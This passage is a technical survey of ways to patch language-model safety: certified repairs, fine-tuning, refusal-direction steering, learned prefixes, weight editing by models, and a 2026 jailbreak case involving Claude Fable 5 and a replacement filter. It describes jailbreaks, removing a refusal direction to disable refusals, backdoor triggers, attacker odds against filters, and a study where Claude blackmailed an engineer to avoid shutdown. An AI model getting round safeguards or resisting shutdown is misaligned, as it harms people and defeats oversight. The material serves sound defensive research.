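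The measured results don't depend on whether the certificate holds in the running system. FORGE regenerates each reply with the edited model, so the text it scores already reflects any shift in the hidden states. WARP isn't affected either, because it edits a layer near the end of a classifier, and that layer plays no part in reading the input.

The remedy is to copy the table before the repair and edit only the copy used for output. For GPT-2 that adds more than 38 million weights. The two tables must also stay separate when other software loads the model later. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.shared.tied_weights* includes a function that makes a tied output layer use the same stored weights as the input table. Such software could merge the tables again if the repaired model's settings still described it as tied. *HeadEdit* (2026) avoids the problem by changing the hidden state just before the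 output step, which has the effect of editing the output table but leaves the stored table unchanged.

Larger models are less exposed. Lopardo and colleagues report that most models with many billions of weights now keep the tables separate, and that in the Qwen3 family, models with up to four billion weights share one table while those with eight billion or more do not. Google's Gemma models are an exception and share the table at every size.

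### Later training

Companies often fine-tune a model for a new task, which usually changes the earlier layers and therefore the hidden states. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve a certified gap. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), researchers have known since at least 2023 that safety properties can weaken even when the new training data are harmless. The paper examines the case in which a model learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, and when this leads it to answer harmful ones too. Screening the answers in the training data would not reveal the problem, because every answer is harmless.

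*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested whether changes in safety came from new data or from the training process itself. Models trained on text they had written themselves became safer at first and ended only slightly less safe than they started. Training on new material reduced safety much more, so the content or format of the data seems to be the main cause of the decline.

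*DataShield* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmless data could still identify harmful prompts but complied more often in general. This is fairly good news for repair because the model may still contain the information a solver needs. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a single safety example fully restored the safety of five fine-tuned models. Replacing a lost repair may therefore need little data, but the developer first has to notice that the repair is gone.

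When anyone can download a model's weights, attackers don't need a copy of the unrepaired original. They can reverse the repair by training the new version to comply, and Kaya notes that people with local weights can remove safety training directly. The proof covers only the file that the developer published, not modified copies. The repair can still prevent accidental abuse by people who leave the weights alone, as FORGE aims to do.

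### What a preservation set leaves out

A preservation set protects only the inputs it lists. Outside FORGE's 50 neutral prompts and its earlier repairs, no constraint prevents a repair from changing the model's French, programming or medical advice. Hsu and colleagues measured lower accuracy and higher perplexity with WARP and FORGE, even though the preservation constraints held almost everywhere.

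The protection is also weak for the prompts on the list, because FORGE only requires the token that originally ranked first to keep a lead of 0.1 logits. Suppose "Paris" originally led "Lyon" by 5 logits, which gives it a 99.3 percent chance against that one competitor at a temperature of 1. A repair could cut the lead to 0.1 and the chance to 52.5 percent, and the preservation certificate would still hold. Greedy decoding would still choose "Paris", but users of a service that samples would get the wrong city almost half the time.

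A developer could protect the size of the lead instead of only its sign, for example by requiring each gap to stay within 0.5 of its old value. Those conditions are still linear, so the solver could handle them, but they would leave much less freedom to make the repair.

### How repairs accumulate

Developers learn of failures over months, so a deployed model would need many repairs. FORGE carries constraints forward, which works well when the output table is separate from the input table. The old hidden states then stay the same, so the software can recheck an old inequality with one multiplication.

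The carried constraints leave gaps, though. At positions repaired earlier in the same reply, FORGE only keeps the top token ahead of its nearest competitor, so a third token could overtake both. A later edit could also change an unprotected word near the start of an old reply. The model would then never reach the repaired position in the state the proof describes, so the old certificate would still be true but would no longer apply to that reply.

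The constraints also limit which solutions are possible. For GPT-2, each FORGE repair has 3,072 unknowns and several hundred constraints, and the solver found a solution every time. But the largest repair sets had 42 prompts. A product with thousands of reported failures could produce more constraints than unknowns, and then a solution might not exist. Hsu and colleagues avoided the last layer in WARP for the same reason.

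Side effects may also add up. FORGE caps the total size of the edits for each prompt, but the stated cap resets with the next prompt. *REPAIR*, a method for editing the same language model many times, was designed to address the instability and conflicts that many successive edits cause. Uyar saw such a conflict with only two patches.

Combining different kinds of repair is riskier still. FORGE's null-space version edits layers in the middle of the model, so using it after the certified version would change the hidden states that every earlier certificate depends on. A developer might well want both, because the null-space version often removed more abuse. The sensible order would be to edit the middle layers first and solve for the output table last.

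### Keeping the certificate valid

The most practical solution is to recheck the certificate after every change. For a finite list of prompts, this takes little compute, since the software only has to run the model once on each prompt and recompute the gaps. Uyar's certificates, which anyone can rerun, already work roughly this way.

Such a check has to use the model that users will get. A developer who plans to ship a 4-bit copy could round the earlier layers first, compute the hidden states from the rounded model, and then repair an output table kept at higher precision. *Q-resafe* (2025) similarly applies its safety patches, which come with no proof, to the compressed model. A check of ordinary behavior also needs a baseline. In Kaya's tests, an 8-bit copy had about the same overall rate of harmful replies as the original, but the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, so counting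 changed verdicts would raise many false alarms.

Larger margins help against sampling and rounding. At a temperature of 1, limiting a single competitor's probability to 1 percent requires a logit gap of about 4.6, or 46 times FORGE's margin. Du and colleagues point out that rounding can't reverse a gap that is more than twice the largest error in any logit. Murray has built a certifier for region certificates that accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per input, but it covers only simple networks and excludes the smooth activation functions that most language models use.

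Larger margins protect much less against changes in the text. In the two-number example, suppose the developer wants a margin of 4.6 both for refusing the jailbreak and for answering the harmless prompt. The solver can get this by making the difference between the two rows 46 times as long. But the certified radius is the margin divided by that length, and both grow by the same factor, so the radius stays at 0.12. Both prompts now get the right answer 99 percent of the time under sampling, but a slightly different system prompt can still reverse either answer.

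The developer can also hold the deployment settings constant. Greedy decoding removes the sampling problem but makes replies less varied. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminates the variation between machines, although Du and colleagues found that it added 38 percent to the response time even with the weights stored in 16 bits. Specially written software can make replies identical regardless of the batch, as *Stochastic CHAOS* reports. A company that runs its own servers could do all of this and also freeze the system prompt.

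The operator can't control what users type or what tools return. The software could check whether the model's full input matches one on the certified list and rely on the guarantee only when it does, but a lookup table of stored replies would then work just as well.

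## Patching by fine-tuning and steering

A developer who doesn't need a certificate has more ways to patch a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, steering changes the hidden states while the model runs, and a learned prefix puts extra numbers in front of the user's text. All three can affect layers that FORGE's exact certificates can't cover. Researchers have tried them on larger models and against real jailbreaks, but only tests can show whether they work.

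### What fine-tuning rewards

To teach refusals, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to give those replies. For a request *x* and a refusal made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

*L* = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

It is small when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability. The training software calculates how *L* would respond to a tiny change in each weight, which is the gradient ∇*L*, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

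θ ← θ − η∇*L*

Here θ stands for the weights, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

A gradient step moves toward a stated gap but, unlike a repair solver, doesn't have to reach it. In the two-number example, the first jailbreak starts with a gap of −0.7. Three steps on that prompt, with a learning rate of 0.05, change the gap to −0.37, −0.07 and then 0.19. After two steps, the loss has fallen by about a third, but the model still complies.

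Training on several prompts adds up their losses, so a step can lower the total while raising the loss on one prompt. In the same example, a solver reports that no repair can satisfy all three prompts. Training on them instead produces gaps of about 0.11 and 2.77 for the jailbreaks and 0.37 for the harmless prompt. The model then refuses all three, and the developer discovers this only by testing.

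In a full network, the gradient accurately predicts the change in loss only for very small steps, so a step of ordinary size can overshoot and even raise the loss on the example used to compute it. No single step is guaranteed to fix the model's response to a particular prompt, but the developer can keep training until every listed prompt passes a test.

Developers also use adversarial training, but searching through text for new attacks is slow, so some methods disturb the model's internal numbers instead. Latent adversarial training, for example, aims for

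min over θ of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *h* + δ)]

where δ is a disturbance of the hidden state *h*. The inner search looks for the disturbance that makes the refusal least likely, and training then makes the refusal more likely again. The goal resembles a region repair around *h*, but a search that finds no bad disturbance doesn't prove that none exists.

### Patching from a few observed jailbreaks

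*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) measured how much protection a developer can get from one captured example of each kind of jailbreak. It covered six kinds, including requests written in code and long conversations that lead up to a forbidden topic. For each kind, a language model made about 1,000 attempts to apply the same trick to other harmful requests. The most effective of the five defenses tested used these attempts to fine-tune a classifier that screens incoming prompts, without changing the chat model's weights.

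New attacks of the same six kinds succeeded 99.6 percent less often than before. Altered versions, such as requests in Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher, succeeded 93.6 percent less often. Text-matching rules written by a language model also worked well on the original kinds but less well on the altered ones. Generating more variations helped far more than using a more capable model to generate them.

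The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to limit such blocking, and they drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection, which probably helped. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so the results don't show how well the classifier would stop adaptive attacks. Such attacks usually got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

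A developer could give the same 1,000 variations to a repair solver, but protection against the next variation would still depend on generalization, as it does with the classifier.

### Restoring refusals with one example

Fine-tuning can need even less data to restore refusals that a model has lost. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues damaged the safety of several models by training them on harmful examples. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered.

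| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The researchers call this full recovery because each model ended at least as safe as it began. However, Mistral still answered one harmful request in six. The models kept nearly all their skill at tasks such as writing database queries. Recovery took no more passes for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights than for one with seven billion. It also worked on GPT-4.1, though OpenAI's service required at least ten training examples.

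How well the repair worked depended on the training example. A damaged Llama 2 model answered 95.2 percent of harmful requests. Training it on one of three general refusals cut that rate to between 0 and 0.3 percent. Training it on a refusal to write malware cut the rate only to 16.4 percent, and training it on a refusal to give tailored financial advice cut it to 15.2 percent.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by breaking the gradient into directions. The 20 strongest directions in each weight matrix accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the gradient, depending on the model. The directions from one general refusal also overlapped with those from the whole set of 256, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. Different refusals apparently change the weights in much the same way, so training on one can have much the same effect as training on many.

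The researchers gave models a backdoor activated by a hidden trigger, then trained them on the same refusal without the trigger. The rate of harmful answers to requests with the trigger fell from 92.7 percent to zero in Llama, from 82.4 to 18.2 percent in Mistral, and from 92.7 to 10.6 percent in Qwen. A point repair that didn't include the trigger would normally have left the backdoor intact. But a gradient step still changes the weights because the loss never quite reaches zero, and here the change happened to weaken the backdoor. However, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived much more safety training, so this may work only on backdoors installed by a short fine-tuning run.

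The study's safety tests used harmful requests without jailbreaks, and its listed measures don't include over-refusal. That omission is serious because training repeatedly on one refusal could easily teach a model to refuse too much.

### Refusal as a direction

Steering uses a direction in the hidden states that is associated with a behavior. To find one for refusal, a researcher runs the model on harmful prompts that it refuses and on harmless ones that it answers, averages the hidden states of each group at the same layer and token position, and subtracts:

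*r* = average *h* on harmful prompts − average *h* on harmless prompts

Adding *r* to the hidden state should make the model refuse. Removing it should stop the model from refusing, and the formula for this is

*h* − (*h* · *r* / |*r*|²) *r*

Suppose the averages are (4, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −2) for harmless ones, so *r* is (3, 4). For a harmful prompt with the hidden state (4, 2), *h* · *r* is 20 and |*r*|² is 25, so removal subtracts 0.8 × (3, 4) and leaves (1.6, −1.2). This is at right angles to *r*, so later layers receive no component along that direction.

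According to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), Arditi and colleagues introduced these two tests in 2024 and found that refusal in many models depended largely on one direction. Later researchers have found several directions involved in refusal, but when Coalson and Hong removed just the main one from four models, harmful answers still rose sharply. They also found that all six kinds of jailbreak they tested weakened that direction in the hidden states, by up to 83 percent, so attacks that look very different may work partly by suppressing the same direction.

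Adding the refusal direction back to stop jailbreaks may also make a model refuse harmless prompts. In one Llama 3 model, adding any one of three refusal directions to harmless prompts made the model refuse more than 90 percent of them. A steering patch therefore needs a rule for when it applies, as CertiPatch has for its families of prompts, and such a rule is hardest to write for jailbreaks.

Removing a direction is simpler because it can apply to every prompt, and it can be made permanent by editing the weights. If *u* is *r* scaled to length 1, replacing each matrix *W* that writes to the hidden state with *W* − *uu*ᵀ*W* stops those matrices from writing anything along *u*. Anyone who has the weights can use this edit to switch off refusals that depend on one direction.

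### Training several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong tried to make refusal survive the loss of any one direction. They fine-tuned each model in ten rounds:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, from the hidden states at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts anyway, while keeping its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

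The training set contained 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones. The table compares this fail-closed training with four other ways of fine-tuning for safety, with results averaged over five models of 2 to 14 billion weights. The third column gives the share of harmless prompts from the XSTest collection that the models answered. These prompts resemble dangerous ones, for example by asking how to "kill" a computer process.

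| Training | Jailbreak success | Answered on XSTest | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 63.4% |
| Refusals after partial harmful answers | 11.1% | 58.8% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial changes to the input's numbers | 4.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| Removing one refusal direction | 3.3% | 59.6% | 62.8% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 62.9% |

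Every method blocked most of the jailbreaks, so they differed mainly in over-refusal. Fail-closed training did best, but it still raised refusals on XSTest from 8 to 20 percent. Its training data included 200 other prompts from XSTest, which may have given it an advantage. Its small lead over latent adversarial training in blocking jailbreaks could be due to chance.

Three of the six attacks searched for prompts that worked on each defended model, which is a harder test than using a fixed list of prompts. Fail-closed training did less well than the average suggests against an attack that reverses the order of the words. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced that attack's success rate from 82 percent to 21.5 percent, while latent adversarial training stopped the attack completely.

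The harmless examples serve the same purpose as a preservation set, but without a guarantee that the model's behavior on them will be preserved. When Coalson and Hong gave these examples no weight in training the smallest model, it answered only 40.8 percent of harmless prompts. With the highest weight they tried, it answered 94.5 percent, while the jailbreak success rate rose from 0.1 to 1.8 percent.

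To check that the finished model had several ways to refuse, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from a Llama 3 model. It still answered only 1 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 97 percent for a version whose training had removed only the latest direction each time. This redundancy seems to be a real improvement. But the last five directions were barely active on any prompts, and a model that refuses with all ten removed must be relying on something else. Coalson and Hong suspect non-linear mechanisms that this kind of search can't find. Nobody has shown that an attacker couldn't suppress those as well.

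### Patches shipped like software

A learned prefix leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and the prefix adds more lists of the same length, which needn't correspond to any real token. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, used prefixes of 50 such lists. For a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, that is about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003 percent of the model's size.

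The method requires a safer model to imitate. Training first adjusts the prefix so that the patched model reproduces the safer model's replies. It then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to adjust the prefix further, so that the patched model favors the safer model's reply over the original's. For toxicity, this took 1,079 examples and 1.7 hours of processor time, and it produced a file of less than five megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the full model.

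The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in five tries, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge exam.

| Model | Toxic, before | Toxic, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.8 | 23.3 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 88.3 | 1.7 | 49.4 | 44.0 |

These reductions are large for such a small patch, although their exact size is uncertain. With 25 tries per prompt, the patched Llama 2 model gave a toxic reply to 12.5 percent of the prompts in one experiment and 43 percent in another. LoRA reduced Llama 2's toxicity score by 73 percent, slightly more than the 69 percent achieved with a prefix, but it slowed the model by 24 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the prefix.

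Arif and colleagues also patched three models that they had trained to be too compliant. These models answered 68 to 70 percent of harmful requests without the prefix and none with it. A plain instruction to give safe responses lowered the rate to between 28 and 57 percent. The prefix also reduced the success rates of three kinds of jailbreak from 100 percent to zero.

The patch may work less well than the refusal results suggest. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal, so a prefix that made the model refuse everything would also have passed these tests. For all three models, the patched version and the safer model it imitated had the same perplexity to four decimal places, as they would if both gave the same stock refusal every time.

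Repairs made with prefixes also interfere with each other. With a prefix trained only to reduce toxicity, 43 percent of prompts drew a toxic reply. Training the same prefix further to reduce gender bias raised this to 58 percent, and then training it to refuse harmful requests raised it to 85 percent. Placing separately trained prefixes one after another resulted in 93 percent, and averaging them removed almost all the benefit. FORGE's carried constraints are meant to prevent such losses, or at least to make the solver report a conflict.

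A developer who wants both a prefix and a certified repair would have to install the prefix before the repair, as with edits to the middle layers. People who run the model themselves can also leave the prefix off.

### Language models that edit weights

In studies published in November 2026, language models edited a target model's weights without gradients or a repair solver. The editing model inspects the target's answers and weights, writes code that changes some of the weights, tests the result, and keeps or discards the edit. This resembles FORGE's cycle of editing and regenerating, but it does not require proving an inequality.

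In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra edit two Qwen3.5 models, with up to 50 test requests per attempt. One edit changed only 1,023 of the smaller model's 0.8 billion weights and raised its accuracy on a set of math problems from 8.4 to 37.8 percent. In the earlier study that introduced the method, most of the improvement came from keeping the model from getting stuck in loops.

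The results varied widely. Two more attempts at the same task gained 27.3 and 5 points, and in six of the 16 attempts Astra kept the original weights. Gains during development often vanished on new questions. One edit to the nine-billion-weight model gained 29.7 points on the development problems but lost 0.35 on the final test.

Some of this shrinkage is expected whenever an editor tries many changes and picks the one that scores best. Suppose an editor tests 50 useless edits, each on a different set of 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50 percent after every edit. The best edit will typically appear to gain about 11 points by luck alone. Developers who select safety patches by test score face the same problem, so the final test should use prompts that were not used in the selection.

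*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) added such a check. A 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model edited its own weights, and the software tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edits in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. Smaller models in the same family did badly at editing themselves. In a session without the check, the nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

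It isn't clear how much a language model's reasoning contributes when it repairs another model. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, damaged five small models and compared a language model's repairs with those of simpler methods that could make the same kinds of edit. For Pythia, the language model restored accuracy on a word-completion task to 65.6 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for a fixed formula. When the damage affected two parts of the network, a simple script and the language model each raised average accuracy from 24.9 to 71.3 percent.

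None of these studies tested refusals or jailbreaks. For a safety patch, the editor would also need a trustworthy score for harm.

### Whether a patch carries over to new cases

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show how a patch can pass its test without fixing the underlying problem. They studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehavior on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on replies that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and using more data reduced it to about 1 percent.

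Training the model on cases like those in the test did not reduce its misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the test results then look reassuring even though the model has hardly improved elsewhere.

Training on quite different material worked better. One dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and asked Claude for advice, improved the test results as much as the larger set of similar cases did, using three million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

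These findings concern broad misbehavior, and Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak. Point repairs also make most sense for such problems. A point repair limits the fix to its listed cases even more tightly than training on similar cases does, and its requirements don't specify why a request is harmful. If a jailbreak is a symptom of a wider weakness, a repair that fixes the model's responses to the known prompts could hide that weakness from the developer's tests.

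### The methods compared

The figures below come from different models and tests, so they give a sense of scale but not a ranking.

| | Point repair | Fine-tuning | Steering | Learned prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Proof of stated gaps on listed inputs, under fixed conditions | Test results only | Test results only; exhaustive for CertiPatch's small families | Test results only |
| Reach to unseen inputs | FORGE cut toxicity by 71–94%; no jailbreak tests | Fail-closed training cut jailbreak success from 28.4% to 1.6% | Can induce refusal on most prompts, harmful or not | Prompts with toxic replies fell from 86–93% to 2–23% |
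| Side effects | Perplexity up 6–20% with FORGE's exact certificates; WARP lost 6–15 points on ordinary text | XSTest refusals rose from 8% to 20% with fail-closed training | Severe over-refusal unless a rule limits when it acts | MMLU down 0.1–5.4 points; later patches undo earlier ones; over-refusal unmeasured |
| Language models tried | Up to about 3 billion weights | Up to 70 billion weights, and GPT-4.1 | 0.4 to 8 billion weights | 7 to 13 billion weights |
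| Data needed | FORGE: 9–42 prompts to repair, 50 to preserve | One refusal to restore lost safety; about 10,000 examples for fail-closed training | Contrasting sets of harmful and harmless prompts | About 1,000 examples and a safer model to imitate |

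## The 2026 patch of Claude Fable 5 and what a proof would have added

A filter can patch a deployed model without changing its weights or hidden states. Anthropic used one to fix Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model and Anthropic to take it offline.

### From a reported bypass to a government order

Anthropic released one model in two versions on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security partners, and Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier fires, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. An outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.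 Longer attacks were more promising, and the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short trial.

On June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users.

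The two sides describe that day differently. Officials say they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that the executive had declined. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he said other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

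A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models without giving details of the threat. Another source denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic said publicly that it suspected no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

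Much of the dispute was about how serious the bypass was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, though it comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. On June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, still described the severity as contested.

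Officials lifted the controls on June 30 without getting the bypass-proof guardrails they had reportedly demanded. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic instead promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

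### A new filter

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to catch the behavior in Amazon's report. The company doesn't report repairing Fable 5's weights. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and in the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

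The extra false alarms are partly due to how Anthropic sets its filters. It has them block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then gets only answers that do little damage. Anthropic places the Amazon bypass within this margin. Widening the margin makes serious failures less likely, but it also blocks more requests from people working on ordinary code near the boundary.

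Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revised another of these filters. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then confirmed by testing, not by proof, that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

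A filter has practical advantages over editing the chat model. Anthropic trained and deployed this one in less than three weeks. Because it runs separately, it can't damage Fable 5's answers to requests it lets through. Anthropic can also lift it for approved users, which is how the same model serves as both Fable and Mythos.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have started working on a shared scale for jailbreak severity. The draft that Anthropic published after the model returned uses four criteria.

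| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do it | Speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

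The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level for reasons the criteria don't cover, such as a bypass that would take a long time to patch, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably have scored zero, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have chosen a different baseline, so the scale would have narrowed the dispute without settling it. CNAS proposes that government bodies reproduce and rate each jailbreak themselves. Its four criteria overlap with Anthropic's but also include depth, which is whether the jailbreak works only on a single message or also in long tasks the model carries out by itself.

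Capability gain is a poor fit for a mathematical proof because it depends on what other tools can do, which no inequality between a network's outputs can express. Anthropic illustrates this dependence with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that leads a model to find it today scores zero, even if the model's reply is the same.

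### What later releases changed

Anthropic has since loosened its filters. The August update to the biology filter led Fable 5 to pass about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, and some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

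Part of that drop came from a change in policy. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them, as it explains in a passage quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. In its release documentation, Anthropic adds that the safety margin is wider because the model is more capable, and that the filters still produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. It also reports no evidence of a jailbreak at the critical level, the highest on its scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2, released on November 9, is still the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart.

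### What a 99 percent block rate means

If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With a better filter, the attacker needs more attempts to reach the same chance of success.

| Share blocked | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 300 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
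|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 29,956 |

Anthropic says "over 99 percent" without giving the number of tests, so any of these rows could apply. Even tests with no failures would leave some doubt. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 random tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent, so 1,000 tests without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. At a rate of 0.3 percent, someone who tries 300 times has a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer would need about 89,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that 300 tries have at most a 1 percent chance of success.

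Blocked attempts leave a record that helps the defender. If the filter blocks 99 percent of attempts, an attacker is blocked 99 times on average before the first success. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to find such patterns. If it closed accounts after 20 blocked requests, each account would have an 18 percent chance of succeeding before it was closed, and the attacker would need five or six accounts on average.

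The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real ones aren't. Resending a blocked prompt may achieve nothing, since a classifier normally gives the same text the same score, and in that case the formula overstates the attacker's chances. But it understates them when attackers learn from their failures. In one of Anthropic's launch tests, an automated attacker worked through 400 turns, restarting or rewinding the conversation whenever the filter blocked it. If the chance of success starts at 1 percent and is multiplied by 1.1 after each failure, an attacker needs 36 tries for a 95 percent chance of success, compared with 299 without learning.

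Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. A test of the reported technique probably uses variations that the developer thought of, and attackers look for ones the developer missed. Once someone finds a prompt that works reliably, everyone who copies it succeeds close to 100 percent of the time, whatever the average success rate was in testing.

### What a certificate would have had to cover

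The narrowest useful certificate would have covered the exact prompts in Amazon's report. A point repair of Fable 5's weights might have guaranteed that the response to each of those prompts began with a refusal token, if the method could handle a model almost certainly far larger than any language model repaired so far. Either that repair or a simple filter matching the prompts' text would have eliminated the remaining fraction of a percent for those prompts.

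A certificate for the technique would have had to cover every codebase a user might supply and every phrasing of the request, and someone would first have had to define that set. Officials wanted a broader safeguard that held for every possible prompt. No existing repair method comes close to providing one for an open-ended model.

The condition on the replies would have been just as difficult to define. Anthropic intended Fable 5 to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow the discovery of those they can. Defining harm is a general problem, but it is especially awkward here because the definition changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic's policy also changed. If the company had certified in July that Fable would refuse to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, it would probably have had to deliberately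 violate that guarantee with the September release.

A proof would have done little to settle the dispute in June between officials and Anthropic. They disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was and how easily people would find others. Nobody doubted that Anthropic could block the reported prompts.

### Repairing the filter

Certified repair suits the filter better than it suits Fable 5, because a filter only chooses between "allow" and "block", while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. WARP corrected every listed sentence for two-label classifiers, and the last-layer method of Nawas and colleagues repaired an image classifier on 10,000 photographs. No published work appears to have tried certified repair on a filter of this kind, so the case for it is an inference from results on other classifiers.

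The specification is also simpler. Suppose the filter computes a score *w* · *h* from its last hidden state *h* and blocks the request when the score reaches 3. The specification would require each known bypass to score at least 3.1 and each harmless request on the preservation list to score at most 2.9. The developer doesn't have to guess how a refusal will begin, and the filter's decision involves no random sampling.

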